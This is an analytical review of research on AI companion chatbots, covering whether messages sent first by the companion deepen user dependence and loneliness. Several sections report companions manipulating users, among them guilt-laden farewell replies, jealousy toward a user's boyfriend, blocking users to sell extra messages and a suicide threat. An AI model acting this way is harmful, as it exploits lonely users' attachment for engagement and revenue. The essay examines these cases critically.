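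For a companion, the behaviour in question is opening the app. Someone whose companion messages every afternoon from the first day may talk to it daily without ever getting into the habit of starting a conversation, so the number of user-started conversations would stay low. A user who opened the app every evening for months before the messages began already has a routine, and a study of how habits form can't show whether an afternoon message would break it.

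Renfree, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Don't Kick the Habit*, studied what happens when the prompts stop by interviewing 16 current and former users of Lift, an app for building habits such as exercise or meditation. Half used its reminders, and many valued its "streaks", which count consecutive days of success. Most said the app had helped them change some behaviours. But all of them had stopped using it at least for a while, and during these breaks they often dropped the new behaviours too. Renfree and colleagues conclude that people had come to depend on the app to keep up their new behaviours.

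Some of these lapses probably had another cause. People stopped using Lift when they changed jobs, moved house or had children, and any of these could have ended a meditation routine by itself. Several participants blamed the loss of the app directly, but interviews can't reliably separate the two causes. Neither Renfree et al. nor Stawarz et al. measured whether reminders changed how often people opened an app unprompted.

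The dependence that Renfree and colleagues describe is also almost the opposite of one-sided dependence on a companion. Lift's users needed prompts to keep doing something that took effort. If conversations with a companion depended on prompts in the same way, someone trying to cut down might be able to stop just by turning off notifications.

But talking to a companion differs from doing press-ups, because a lonely user may need no push to do it and may value the message itself as a sign that someone is thinking of them. Turning off the messages would then take away what the user relies on, and it would matter much less whether they had formed a habit of opening the app. The ComPeer student who had come to take the chatbot's care for granted could be either kind of user. Its messages never stopped for long enough during his three weeks with it to show which.

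## Whether companion use feeds on itself and replaces people

Students using ComPeer had nearly twice as many conversations when the chatbot could message first. Extra conversations are a problem only if they make people more dependent on the chatbot or leave them with less human contact. Researchers have looked for both effects in trials lasting two to five weeks and in studies covering a year or more. None of these studies varied who started the conversation, so their results concern the effects of using a companion, however the conversations begin. In the trials, people mostly talked to a chatbot because the researchers had asked them to, and the longer studies measured how often people used chatbots, why they used them or what they posted online.

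### People who used the chatbot more than others

In a four-week trial run with OpenAI, Fang and colleagues at MIT randomly assigned 981 participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also randomly assigned them to talk about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But whatever their condition, participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use.

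The lack of an effect means only that no voice or subject was detectably worse than another. It doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless, because everyone in the trial used it.

The heavier use may not have caused the worse outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk. Suppose 20 of 100 participants go through a breakup in the second week. They become lonelier and start talking to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day, while everyone else keeps to five. By the end of the month, the heavy users are lonelier than the light users, even though the chatbot has not affected anyone's loneliness. Adjusting for how lonely participants were at the start doesn't remove this problem, because the breakups happened later.

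Dependence could also lead to heavy use. Someone who finds a chatbot hard to put down will use it more, so dependent people would be heavy users even if heavy use never made anyone dependent. Heavy use may still cause dependence, and researchers could test this by assigning the amount of use, for instance by asking half the participants to talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day and the other half for 30.

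### Whom people say they would confide in

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, draw a more worrying conclusion from the same trial. At the start and end of the month, participants had said whether they would rather discuss personal matters with a person or with an AI. The answers changed as follows:

| Assigned topic | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
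|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Shi and colleagues attribute this to path dependence, in which earlier choices influence later ones. Someone asks ChatGPT for help with a tense email, mentions being upset and gets an unexpectedly kind reply. Next time they are upset, they are more likely to go to ChatGPT and less likely to call a friend. Use would then lead to more use, even if the chatbot never messaged first.

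The trial tests only the early part of that loop. It suggests that a month of personal conversations changes whom people say they would turn to. It can't show that the new preference leads to more conversations, because participants were told to talk to ChatGPT every day and measurements stopped when the month ended.

These shifts are better evidence of cause than the link between heavy use and loneliness, because participants were randomly assigned their topics. The non-personal group also used ChatGPT for a month, so familiarity alone can't explain why the personal group changed. But the preference question was not one of the trial's four main outcomes, and Shi and colleagues report the change within each group rather than a test of the difference between groups. The question also covers exactly what the personal group had been practising for 28 days.

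The two sets of results are compatible. A month of short conversations may be enough to change whom people say they would confide in but not how much they see other people. Or the stated preference may never affect what people do; Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it may not match behaviour. They go too far in calling path dependence "a feature of ordinary exposure". That description fits the open-ended group, but the non-personal group also used ChatGPT in an ordinary way and hardly changed.

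Shi and colleagues also argue that AI draws people more strongly than any one human confidant does, because it is available at any hour and never tired or distracted. That is plausible, but the trial didn't compare the two.

### Wanting more while liking less

The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer to testing what makes a chatbot hard to give up. They varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user by using a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a language model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The chatbot ranged from cold and formal to warm and joking, and at the warm end it also talked about itself and claimed to have emotions and life experience.

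Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of five chatbot warmth settings, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with about 400 people at each. They also randomized whether people discussed their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Everyone had the same schedule of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, so the trial did not test whether it matters who starts the conversation.

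At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired a little of the relationship-seeking versions and had come to like the cold ones more.

Separation distress, by contrast, rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions. It rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions, and averaged 6 points higher with them over the month. Meanwhile, people felt less understood by the chatbot and less connected to it. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a desire for social contact that the chatbot doesn't satisfy.

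The timing of the rise makes it harder to interpret. Most of it came in the last week, and it was measured with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The conversations ended for good that week, so the extra sadness could be a reaction to losing the chatbot, from people whose attachment had been much the same for weeks. Sadness at losing a companion is still relevant to dependence, but it is weaker evidence that attachment keeps growing with use.

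Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5 and were lower at the maximum. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models on warmth and found that it had increased between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model corresponded to a setting of about 0.28, so making a typical model somewhat warmer would move it closer to the peak.

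Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's tone and what it said about itself, not how often it messaged first. Their results therefore don't show that a moderate number of unprompted messages would also create the most attachment. Someone can find a companion's warmth excessive without minding how often it writes, or the reverse.

The trial gives some evidence that use feeds on itself. After a month with a relationship-seeking version, people rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used a cold version. Emotional conversations raised this rating by 7.5 points compared with political ones. People with more separation distress also expected to seek more companionship. These findings cover only intentions. The researchers fixed the number of conversations, so they couldn't observe whether people who wanted more would come back more often.

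Relationship-seeking also led more people to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. Based on changes in people's ratings, not diagnoses, they estimate one additional case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate rises to one for every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a warm version instead of political conversations with a cold one.

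The warm versions showed no sign of damaging people's relationships with others. On a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness, people who used them ended the month 0.04 standard deviations better off than people who used cold ones, with a confidence interval from 0.02 worse to 0.10 better. Any harmful effect of warmth within a month was therefore probably very small. The comparison doesn't rule out harm from chatbots in general, because both groups talked to one every weekday.

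In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them, but memory had few other effects. Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit how much chatbots remember from one emotional conversation to the next, because they argue that memory speeds up attachment. The trial weakens the case for such a limit, at least for chatbots that only reply. A chatbot that asks unprompted about yesterday's job interview might affect people differently from one that shows it remembers the interview only after they bring it up.

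### Loneliness and use over a year

If companion use feeds on itself through loneliness, lonely people should turn to chatbots and then become lonelier. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tested both predictions in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). They surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months, asking each time how often people had used chatbots socially in the previous four months and how emotionally isolated they had felt.

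People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, and increased use predicted increased isolation later. The fact that some people are always lonely and always use chatbots can't easily explain these increases, but something that changed during the year could. For example, someone becoming depressed might turn to a chatbot in spring and feel isolated by summer, even if the chatbot didn't contribute.

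Folk and Dunn asked about major events, such as breakups and house moves, to allow for some of these changes. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that such events did not predict an increase in chatbot use. Breakups and moves are therefore less likely explanations, but a gradual decline in mental health could still be one, since it needn't begin with an event.

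The evidence for the second half of the loop, in which chatbot use increases isolation, also depends on how loneliness is measured. Chatbot use predicted greater isolation when isolation was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The broader measure is more stable, so it may have missed a small change over four months, or the single question may have picked up a passing mood. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

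Even if isolation increases chatbot use and chatbot use increases isolation, the two effects needn't produce a spiral. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10-point rise in isolation increases chatbot use by 2 points, and that each extra point of use adds 0.2 points of isolation. The original rise then adds only 0.4 points of isolation, and the next round adds almost nothing. Hedrih reports that between 26% and 30% of participants used chatbots socially at each survey, and that the average frequency did not change significantly over the year. A strong loop affecting many people should have raised that average, although a few people's use could have climbed without changing it much. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, so some of those people may also have dropped out.

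A small effect could still matter for a companion that adds one conversation a day. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that even small increases in use affected loneliness in Folk and Dunn's data. But the surveys didn't record who started the conversations, and people who seek out a chatbot when they feel isolated may differ from people who answer one that messages them first.

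In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied posts on the discussion site Reddit rather than using questionnaires. They identified 3,451 people who had posted phrases such as "my Replika", then collected everything they had written on the site in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They compared these people with about 13,000 people from forums about voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and about 17,000 from forums about films and cute animals.

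Researchers matched Replika users with similar people from comparison groups and compared how each group's language had changed. Suppose, using invented figures, that posts expressing loneliness rose from 2.0% to 2.6% among Replika users and from 2.0% to 2.2% among the others. The method would attribute the 0.4-percentage-point difference between these rises to Replika. In the real data, Replika users wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts than the comparison would predict. They also expressed more emotion and grief, wrote more readably, and focused more on other people.

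The increased attention to other people suggests that users weren't simply withdrawing, though writing about people isn't the same as seeing them. The increase in expressions of loneliness and suicidal thoughts is more worrying, but the timing makes it hard to attribute to the app. Someone may first post in a Replika forum months after they start using the app, and a crisis could be what prompts them to post. Matching people on their earlier posts can't fully account for a crisis that has only just begun.

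In February 2023, early in the period from which Yuan and colleagues drew their Replika users, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app, and many users were distraught. Part of the increase in grief could come from losing a companion rather than from having one. The study also can't separate the effects of conversations Replika started from those of conversations users started, because Reddit posts don't record who started them.

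Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) similarly reports that, among people with few social ties, those who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. But people in this group who are already struggling also have the most reason to seek support, so it is again hard to tell which causes the other.

### Losing a companion

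The reaction to Replika's change is some of the clearest evidence that existing users can find a companion hard to give up. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes work by De Freitas and colleagues that compared Reddit posts before and after Replika removed the feature, and before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both changes made users angry, but Replika's produced more sadness and more language suggesting poor mental health.

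De Freitas and colleagues also asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their companion, other technologies or a beloved pet. Users expected to mourn the companion more than any other technology, including favourite apps, games and cars. They expected to mourn only the pet more. They did not expect losing the companion to disappoint them noticeably more than the other losses, which suggests that by mourning they meant more than annoyance. They felt closer to the companion than to anyone in their lives except a close family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships.

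These people had chosen a companion app and stayed with it, so their attachment doesn't show what would happen to a typical person who started using one. The comparison between Replika and ChatGPT doesn't isolate the effect of a companion's messages, because the users differed as well as the products.

An attachment like this may also transfer easily. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, 110 people who already had AI companions talked once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot that the researchers had built. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but by the third week their views of the two had become significantly more alike. If part of the relationship comes from what the user brings to it, someone who deletes a companion app could rebuild much the same relationship elsewhere, so quitting one app would be weak evidence that the dependence had ended.

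### When researchers assign the use

Trials that ask people to use a chatbot have found much less harm than studies of people who choose to use one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The games were a good comparison because they also involved typing alone on a device and rewarded regular use. Both groups did their task about 6.6 days a week, and 155 people finished.

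The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a scale that includes belonging to a community), or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the games group, averaging about 1.9 compared with about 1.5 on a five-point scale. This difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. If Replika had been satisfying people's need for company, its users should have reported a weaker wish for it than the games group. The questions asked about wanting "someone to talk to", which could include Replika, so the result doesn't show that people wanted more human contact.

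People who saw Replika as more humanlike believed it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. But their social health did not differ correspondingly. They may have been mistaken about the benefit, or the benefit may have been too small for the scale to detect.

Guingrich and Graziano did not vary whether the companion or the user started conversations, though their own messages gave Replika users a reason to start one. They sent both groups reminders about their daily task, every day in the first week and every three or four days after that. They also paid bonuses for regular participation, so the number of days on which people used Replika can't show how much they wanted to use it.

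A longer follow-up also found no clear effect of assigned use. In a 2024 experiment, 89 people were asked to use an AI system such as ChatGPT or Gemini for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, for things like talking through personal struggles, while another 60 used AI as they normally would. Attachment to the AI increased in the first group, but dependence did not measurably increase in either. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 of these people again a year later. After correction for multiple comparisons, the groups did not differ in dependence, problematic use, social connectedness or loneliness.

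The follow-up included 69 people from one group and 45 from the other, enough to reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The group told to use AI was somewhat lonelier (p = 0.024 before correction), but this was one of eight comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 18% of the time. People with mental health conditions were also more likely to drop out, and the effects may be largest for them.

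The contrast between assigned and chosen use could mean that chatbots do little harm and that people who are already struggling use them more. But the assigned amounts were small, and ten minutes a day may be harmless even if two hours isn't. Choosing to use a chatbot might also matter in itself. Someone who opens a companion because they feel bad, and then feels better, has a reason to do it again that someone carrying out a researcher's task may not have.

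Conversations that a companion starts fall somewhere in between, because the user hasn't sought them out but does decide whether to answer. If harm comes from turning to a companion when distressed, a greeting that arrives when the user feels fine may do little harm. It could do more if it arrives when the user is distressed, or if the user learns from it that the companion is available at such times.

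### Who develops problematic use

Suh and colleagues also found that people who were more motivated to use AI in 2024, whether for company, escape, entertainment or practical help, scored higher on problematic use in 2025. The correlation with overall motivation was 0.55. At the 2025 follow-up, problematic use correlated more strongly with emotional use (0.69) than with frequency of use (0.44).

Part of that difference comes from overlap between the questionnaires. The measure of emotional use covers using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, and the problematic-use scale covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Someone who uses AI to relieve anxiety will score higher on both, even if doing so causes no trouble.

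The results also don't show that use led to problems. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only once, and most of the people who were most motivated in 2024 remained so in 2025, with a correlation of 0.75. This seems to reflect stable differences between people, which can look like a feedback loop in phone records. Some people may want more from AI and have more trouble regulating their use, without either tendency getting worse.

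Problematic use was rare. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint. However, Suh and colleagues had dropped two statements from the scale to avoid overlap with another questionnaire, one about anxiety when AI is unavailable and one about failed attempts to cut down. Those statements are among the most relevant to whether something is hard to give up, so the scores are less informative about this kind of dependence than the scale's name suggests.

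Some researchers object to describing such scores as addiction. *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, a 2025 paper by Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux that Suh and colleagues cite, argues that heavy ChatGPT use shouldn't count as a disorder without clear evidence of lost control, distress and harm to daily life. This is a fair objection to most of the studies here, whose participants were generally functioning well and scored low. It applies less to the narrower claim that people can come to rely on a companion in a way that is hard to give up, since someone can grieve for a companion and still go to work.

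### What companions are compared with

Whether companion use leaves people lonelier also depends on what they would otherwise have done. De Freitas reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The companion is therefore an improvement for someone who would otherwise have spent the evening watching videos. Over a week, each day's conversation brought relief, but the relief did not build up from one day to the next. This gives people a reason to return every day, so a companion could become part of a daily routine without making anyone lonelier.

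A trial with first-semester university students found a clearer advantage for people. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks, and by less among those who talked with a chatbot daily. De Freitas points out that the students had briefly met their partners in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other people.

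These comparisons suggest that companion use does most harm when it replaces contact with people, and little or none when it replaces time alone. The trials didn't measure which it usually replaces. The student trial also didn't separately vary who wrote first. A fellow student can text unprompted, so if the chatbot only replied, part of the advantage of texting a person may have come from sometimes hearing from them first.

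## How a system's initiative differs from a person's

A fellow student who texts unprompted has spent time on the recipient and risked getting no answer, while an AI companion can send the same message without doing either. Initiative may reinforce itself between friends, but people and companions differ in at least six ways that affect whether the same would happen with a companion.

| | A person who writes first | A companion that writes first | Effect on the loop |
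|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching out | Time, awkwardness and the risk of rejection | Close to nothing | Removes one human cause of the loop, but also a limit on messages |
| Competition for the sender's attention | Friends, family and work | Almost none | Strengthens it |
| What silence does to the sender | Discourages them | Whatever the maker has set | Depends on the setting |
| What the message reveals | Often, how much the sender cares | Very little | Strengthens it if the user reads the message as need |
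| Who gains from a reply | Usually both people | The user, perhaps, and the company | Strengthens it where revenue grows with use |
| Who can end the contact | Either person, though it may hurt the other | The user or the company | Weakens it if the user finds leaving easy |

### What it costs to write first

Many people don't get in touch even when they want to. Aknin and Sandstrom (2024), in *People are surprisingly hesitant to reach out to old friends*, asked 453 adults to think of someone they had lost touch with and would be happy to reconnect with. Participants had to have the person's contact details and believe the person would like to hear from them. They spent two minutes writing a message and had another minute to send it, but only 27.8% did. In a separate survey of 401 students, the biggest obstacles were worries that the friend might not want to hear from them and that it would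 be awkward after so long.

Much of the reluctance seems to be about going first. Another 199 young adults, assigned at random to one of two questions, rated their interest in either contacting an old friend right away or hearing from one. Interest averaged 4.9 out of 7 for hearing from a friend and 3.5 for contacting one. People also overestimate how many others will make the first move, which can leave two friends out of touch for a long time while each waits for the other to write. A further group read about one version of the message experiment and guessed, on average, that 56.6% of people had sent their message, when only 27.5% had.

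One of Aknin and Sandstrom's experiments bears directly on self-reinforcement. At a UK university, they randomly assigned 194 people to spend three minutes either messaging current friends and acquaintances or browsing social media. Everyone then had a chance to message an old friend. Of those who had been messaging, 53% did so, compared with 31% of those who had been browsing.

Participants were randomly assigned to practise, so steady differences between people probably don't explain the gap. The experiment is therefore better evidence of self-reinforcement than the falling curve in the Danish phone records. But participants practised by messaging people other than the old friend, and the researchers measured the effect only minutes later, so the experiment doesn't show that texting Ben this week makes Anna more likely to text him next week. Participants who practised had also heard back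 from about one friend, on average, before they decided whether to message the old friend, and those replies may have encouraged them more than writing did.

An AI companion doesn't get nervous about messaging first, so practice can't make its next message easier. This removes one possible reason for each message to make another more likely. But nervousness also limits how often people write. Someone might hesitate so much that they contact an old friend only once a year, while a system without that limit can write every afternoon.

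The same research offers mixed support for crowding out. If people would rather be contacted than reach out first, users may let a companion start their conversations. But the usual reasons for hesitating to reach out barely apply to a chatbot, since users need not worry much about bothering it, so this preference is probably weaker with a companion than with an old friend.

Users' hesitation may matter more for their contact with people. Answering a companion is easier than texting a friend after two years of silence. Someone who always takes the easier option also misses the kind of practice that helped Aknin and Sandstrom's participants.

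### How welcome a message is

People who hesitate also tend to underestimate how much the other person would appreciate hearing from them. Peggy Liu of the University of Pittsburgh and her colleagues document this in *The surprise of reaching out* (2023). They ran 13 preregistered experiments with nearly 6,000 participants, according to *People underestimate the surprising impact of reaching out, study finds*, from the KU School of Business. In one experiment, students wrote a short message to a campus friend they hadn't spoken to in a while and predicted how much the friend would appreciate it. The researchers delivered the messages, and the friends reported appreciating them more than the senders had predicted.

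The underestimate seems to be real but small. In Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The Surprise of Reaching Out"*, 742 people thought of an acquaintance. Those who imagined the acquaintance getting in touch rated their own appreciation at 4.77 out of 7, while those who imagined getting in touch themselves expected the acquaintance to rate theirs at 4.46. Participants may have thought of people they particularly wanted to hear from and doubted that the feeling was mutual, which could explain the gap. The campus experiment is less open to this objection because it compared each prediction with the response of the friend who received the message.

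Peggy Liu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the recipient's surprise, which senders overlook. The gap was larger when the contact was more unexpected and when the two people were less close. A companion's message soon stops being surprising if it arrives at three every afternoon. If people welcome messages largely because they are surprising, a companion's messages should become less rewarding over time, and users would be less drawn to them. But people who are used to the messages, as ComPeer's users seem to be, may still miss them on a day when none arrives.

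A person who underestimates how welcome a message would be may never send it, and so never find out. Companies can also avoid this mistake by counting how many users reply and adjusting the number of messages accordingly.

### Who depends on whom

The sociologist Richard Emerson offers a way to describe relationships in which one side has many more alternatives than the other. According to Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, Ben's dependence on Anna rises with how much he wants what she provides, and falls with how easily he can get it elsewhere. Anna's power over Ben is the amount of resistance from him that she could overcome, and it equals his dependence on her:

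power of Anna over Ben = dependence of Ben on Anna

A second equation, with the names swapped, gives Ben's power over Anna. Emerson illustrates the idea with two children who have only each other to play with and therefore take turns. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child with the new friend now depends less on the original playmate, whose own dependence hasn't changed. Emerson predicts that the child with two friends will slowly come to dominate the original playmate, even if neither understands why.

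A companion's user is like the child with one friend, but the companion may have millions of users. They hardly compete for its attention, because it can write to a million people in the same minute. When Anna spends an evening on the phone with Ben, she can't spend it with anyone else, which limits how many one-sided friendships she can keep going.

Emerson describes four ways the weaker party in a relationship can restore the balance. Ben could come to want less from Anna, or find other friends. He could also make her want more from him, for instance by giving her status, or join forces with her other friends so that she can't simply turn to them instead. A companion's user can lose interest or find other friends, but their affection can't make the system need them. Users acting together might have some influence over the company, which depends on them as a group.

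Willard Waller, another sociologist, made a related point in 1938 with his principle of least interest, which holds that whoever is less interested in continuing a relationship has more control over it. *The principle of least interest* (2006) tests this with dating couples. Over several years, both partners repeatedly reported which of them, if either, was more emotionally involved. The less involved partners felt they had more control over whether the relationship continued, though this doesn't show that they actually did. Unequal involvement was common and tended to stay the same over time, which could reflect either lasting differences between partners or a feedback loop that had already settled.

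The person who always starts the conversation is often the more invested one, because reaching out takes effort and the person who depends more on the contact is more willing to make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting in touch takes either friend 3 points of effort and worry, and that a conversation is worth 5 points to Anna and 2 to Ben. Anna will write and Ben won't, though he enjoys talking when she does. Someone who saw only their phone log could reasonably guess that Anna cares more, because she keeps making an effort that Ben won't. But the guess would be wrong if Ben also valued their conversations at 5 points and was so shy that writing took him 6, because he still wouldn't write.

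A companion's message costs the company a tiny fraction of a penny, so the company has reason to send one whenever it expects to gain more than that. The message is therefore almost no evidence of how much anyone values this particular user. Between friends, the one who starts most of the conversations is often the more dependent, but a companion can start 83% of them without depending on the user at all.

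Between people, the imbalance may also limit itself, because Anna may notice that she is always the one who writes and decide to hold back, whereas a companion won't hold back for that reason. Holding back is the first of Emerson's four ways to restore balance.

### Messages that look like need

Users may read a companion's messages as they would a person's. Chen and Hiniker recruited 16 young adults from seven countries through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and by contacting people who had posted publicly about their experiences. After interviews of about an hour, 13 participants shared screenshots of chats in response to prompts, such as one about a bedtime conversation.

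Some companions told users that they needed them. When one participant said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was making it worry. The participant who suspected that her companion needed company more than she did thought this was because his sense of time came almost entirely from their conversations, and he could feel "alive" only by talking to her. Her reasoning would make sense for a person, since someone who keeps writing probably wants an answer.

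De Freitas argues that such displays of need make users want to look after the companion, in addition to wanting comfort themselves. Leaving then means both losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. This is a theory, and it predicts that displays of need will make leaving harder as users become more attached. If it is right, a message like "I was lonely without you" could deepen dependence in a way that a plain reminder would not.

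Unprompted messages can also openly present the companion as a rival to people in the user's life. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants got jealous responses from her companion when she mentioned her real-life boyfriend, so she started calling him "my boy best friend". While she was visiting his city, she received notifications asking why she was with a person instead of the companion, and one read "I could be better". She disliked this but was still in a relationship with the companion at the time of the study.

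These accounts are examples of what can happen and don't show how common it is. With 16 participants and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the messages made anyone more dependent. Chen and Hiniker acknowledge that people who post publicly about their companions may be unusually heavy users, that participants chose which chats to share, and that stigma may have affected who took part and what they disclosed. The participant who reported jealous notifications shared no chats, so her account relies on memory.

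Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are designed to hold on to their users. Their evidence is stronger on what companions wrote than on why they wrote it. In the most alarming case, a companion threatened suicide when a user wanted to break up. But another user had created that companion, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. The company may not have intended the threat, though it might still be at fault for allowing it.

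### Silence, and who gains from a reply

Silence eventually discourages most people. In the Danish phone records, one person initiated contact an average of 3.2 times in a row before a relationship ended. An AI companion can't become discouraged. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants logged back in several years after leaving her companion, it told her it had missed her, whereas a friend she had ignored for that long might well have given up on the friendship.

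The 

maker decides whether a companion keeps messaging someone who doesn't reply. Meta limits its bots to a single follow-up, so they stop sooner than many friends would. An app that sends worried messages to people who stay away contacts them more when they are silent.

A reply between friends usually benefits both people, while a reply to a companion may comfort the user and can also earn the company money through advertising or paid extras. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that her companion would block her during arguments, leaving her to win him back. This soon used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay for more. Companies that earn more when people write more have a stronger reason to send whatever gets replies than companies that charge a flat fee.

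### Prolonging a conversation and starting one

The most widely quoted figures on how companions retain users come from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). A language model played the user in 200 short chats on each of six companion apps. After four exchanges it said goodbye, and the researchers classified the companion's reply.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to goodbyes used at least one manipulative tactic, most often a suggestion that the user was leaving too soon. Rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, used none. The paper's abstract gives 37% for all 1,200 goodbyes, but the figure is about 31% with Flourish included.

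De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built, sent a goodbye, and received a randomly chosen type of reply. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
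| Says there is one more thing it wants to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

The claim that these tactics increase engagement by up to 14 times is based on the number of messages people sent after the companion hinted that it had more to say. The hint kept people in the conversation about 80 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did. They stayed because they were curious rather than because they expected to enjoy the conversation. Some of the other tactics made people angry, which led them to write back, often briefly. In about three quarters of 250 conversations where people had replied to a manipulative message, they said again that they were leaving.

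Telling users that the companion needed them was the least effective tactic, and it may drive people away. In a separate experiment with 1,137 people, those who read a reply like this rated their intention to stop using the app at 70 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. Hinting that the companion had more to say did not raise this rating. But these participants were judging a fictional app, and people who had talked to the same companion for months might react differently. The researchers varied the length of the earlier chat and found that the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15. They didn't test whether saying the companion needs the user works better on people who are more attached.

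The farewell study tested replies to a goodbye, which prolong a conversation rather than bring people back to one. Someone who has just said goodbye is still looking at the screen and may feel it would be rude to ignore a reply. In about 43% of the conversations the researchers read, people responded politely. A notification that arrives hours later interrupts something else and is easier to ignore. The participants had also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they needed to leave. The increase of up to 14 times is therefore not an estimate of the effect of unprompted messages.

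The same trick could still work in a notification. Chen and Hiniker point out that some dating apps have used teasers such as "someone likes you" to bring people back. A companion could similarly write that it has something to tell the user.

### When a message that cost nothing is still welcome

Someone whom nobody else contacts may be glad to hear from a companion, even though the message took no effort to send. In the experiments that De Freitas reviews, companions relieved loneliness mainly by making people feel heard. A person who is asked about a job interview gets to talk about it, however little effort the question took. Research by Peggy Liu and colleagues shows that being contacted can mean more to someone than the sender expects. But the senders in their experiments were people the recipients knew, so the research can't show that people appreciate a system's messages as much as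 a friend's.

Users can stop a companion's messages more easily than a friend's, if the app lets them switch notifications off. They don't risk hurting anyone or losing a friendship, as they might by ignoring a friend, and they can still open the app whenever they like. For users willing to do this, it is a simple way to break the cycle of messages and replies.

But the people who most welcome the messages may find it hardest to turn them off. In Emerson's account, dependence rises as alternatives become scarcer, so someone who hears from nobody else has the most to lose by muting a companion. Turning off notifications also leaves other reasons to return. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid but couldn't stick to the decision because the characters seemed so lifelike.

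Emerson's account also suggests that a companion's messages would create less dependence if they helped users find other company. Encouraging people to contact a friend may not be enough. Aknin and Sandstrom told some participants that an old friend would probably appreciate a message more than they expected, and 35% sent one, compared with 42% of a control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More people contacted an old friend when they messaged current friends first. A companion could similarly ask a user to text a friend before it starts a chat, though its maker might lose some conversations.

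## A model of the loop and an experiment to test it

When a companion messages first, the user could start fewer conversations because they have already talked to it that day. They could also start more, because talking to it more often builds a habit. A small model shows how these effects combine. It is only an illustration and does not come from any of the studies.

In a given week, a user starts u conversations and the companion sends s opening messages. The user answers a fraction r of them, so the week's total is

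x = u + r × s

The following week, the two sides behave like this:

next s = m × x

next u = b + h × x − c × (next s)

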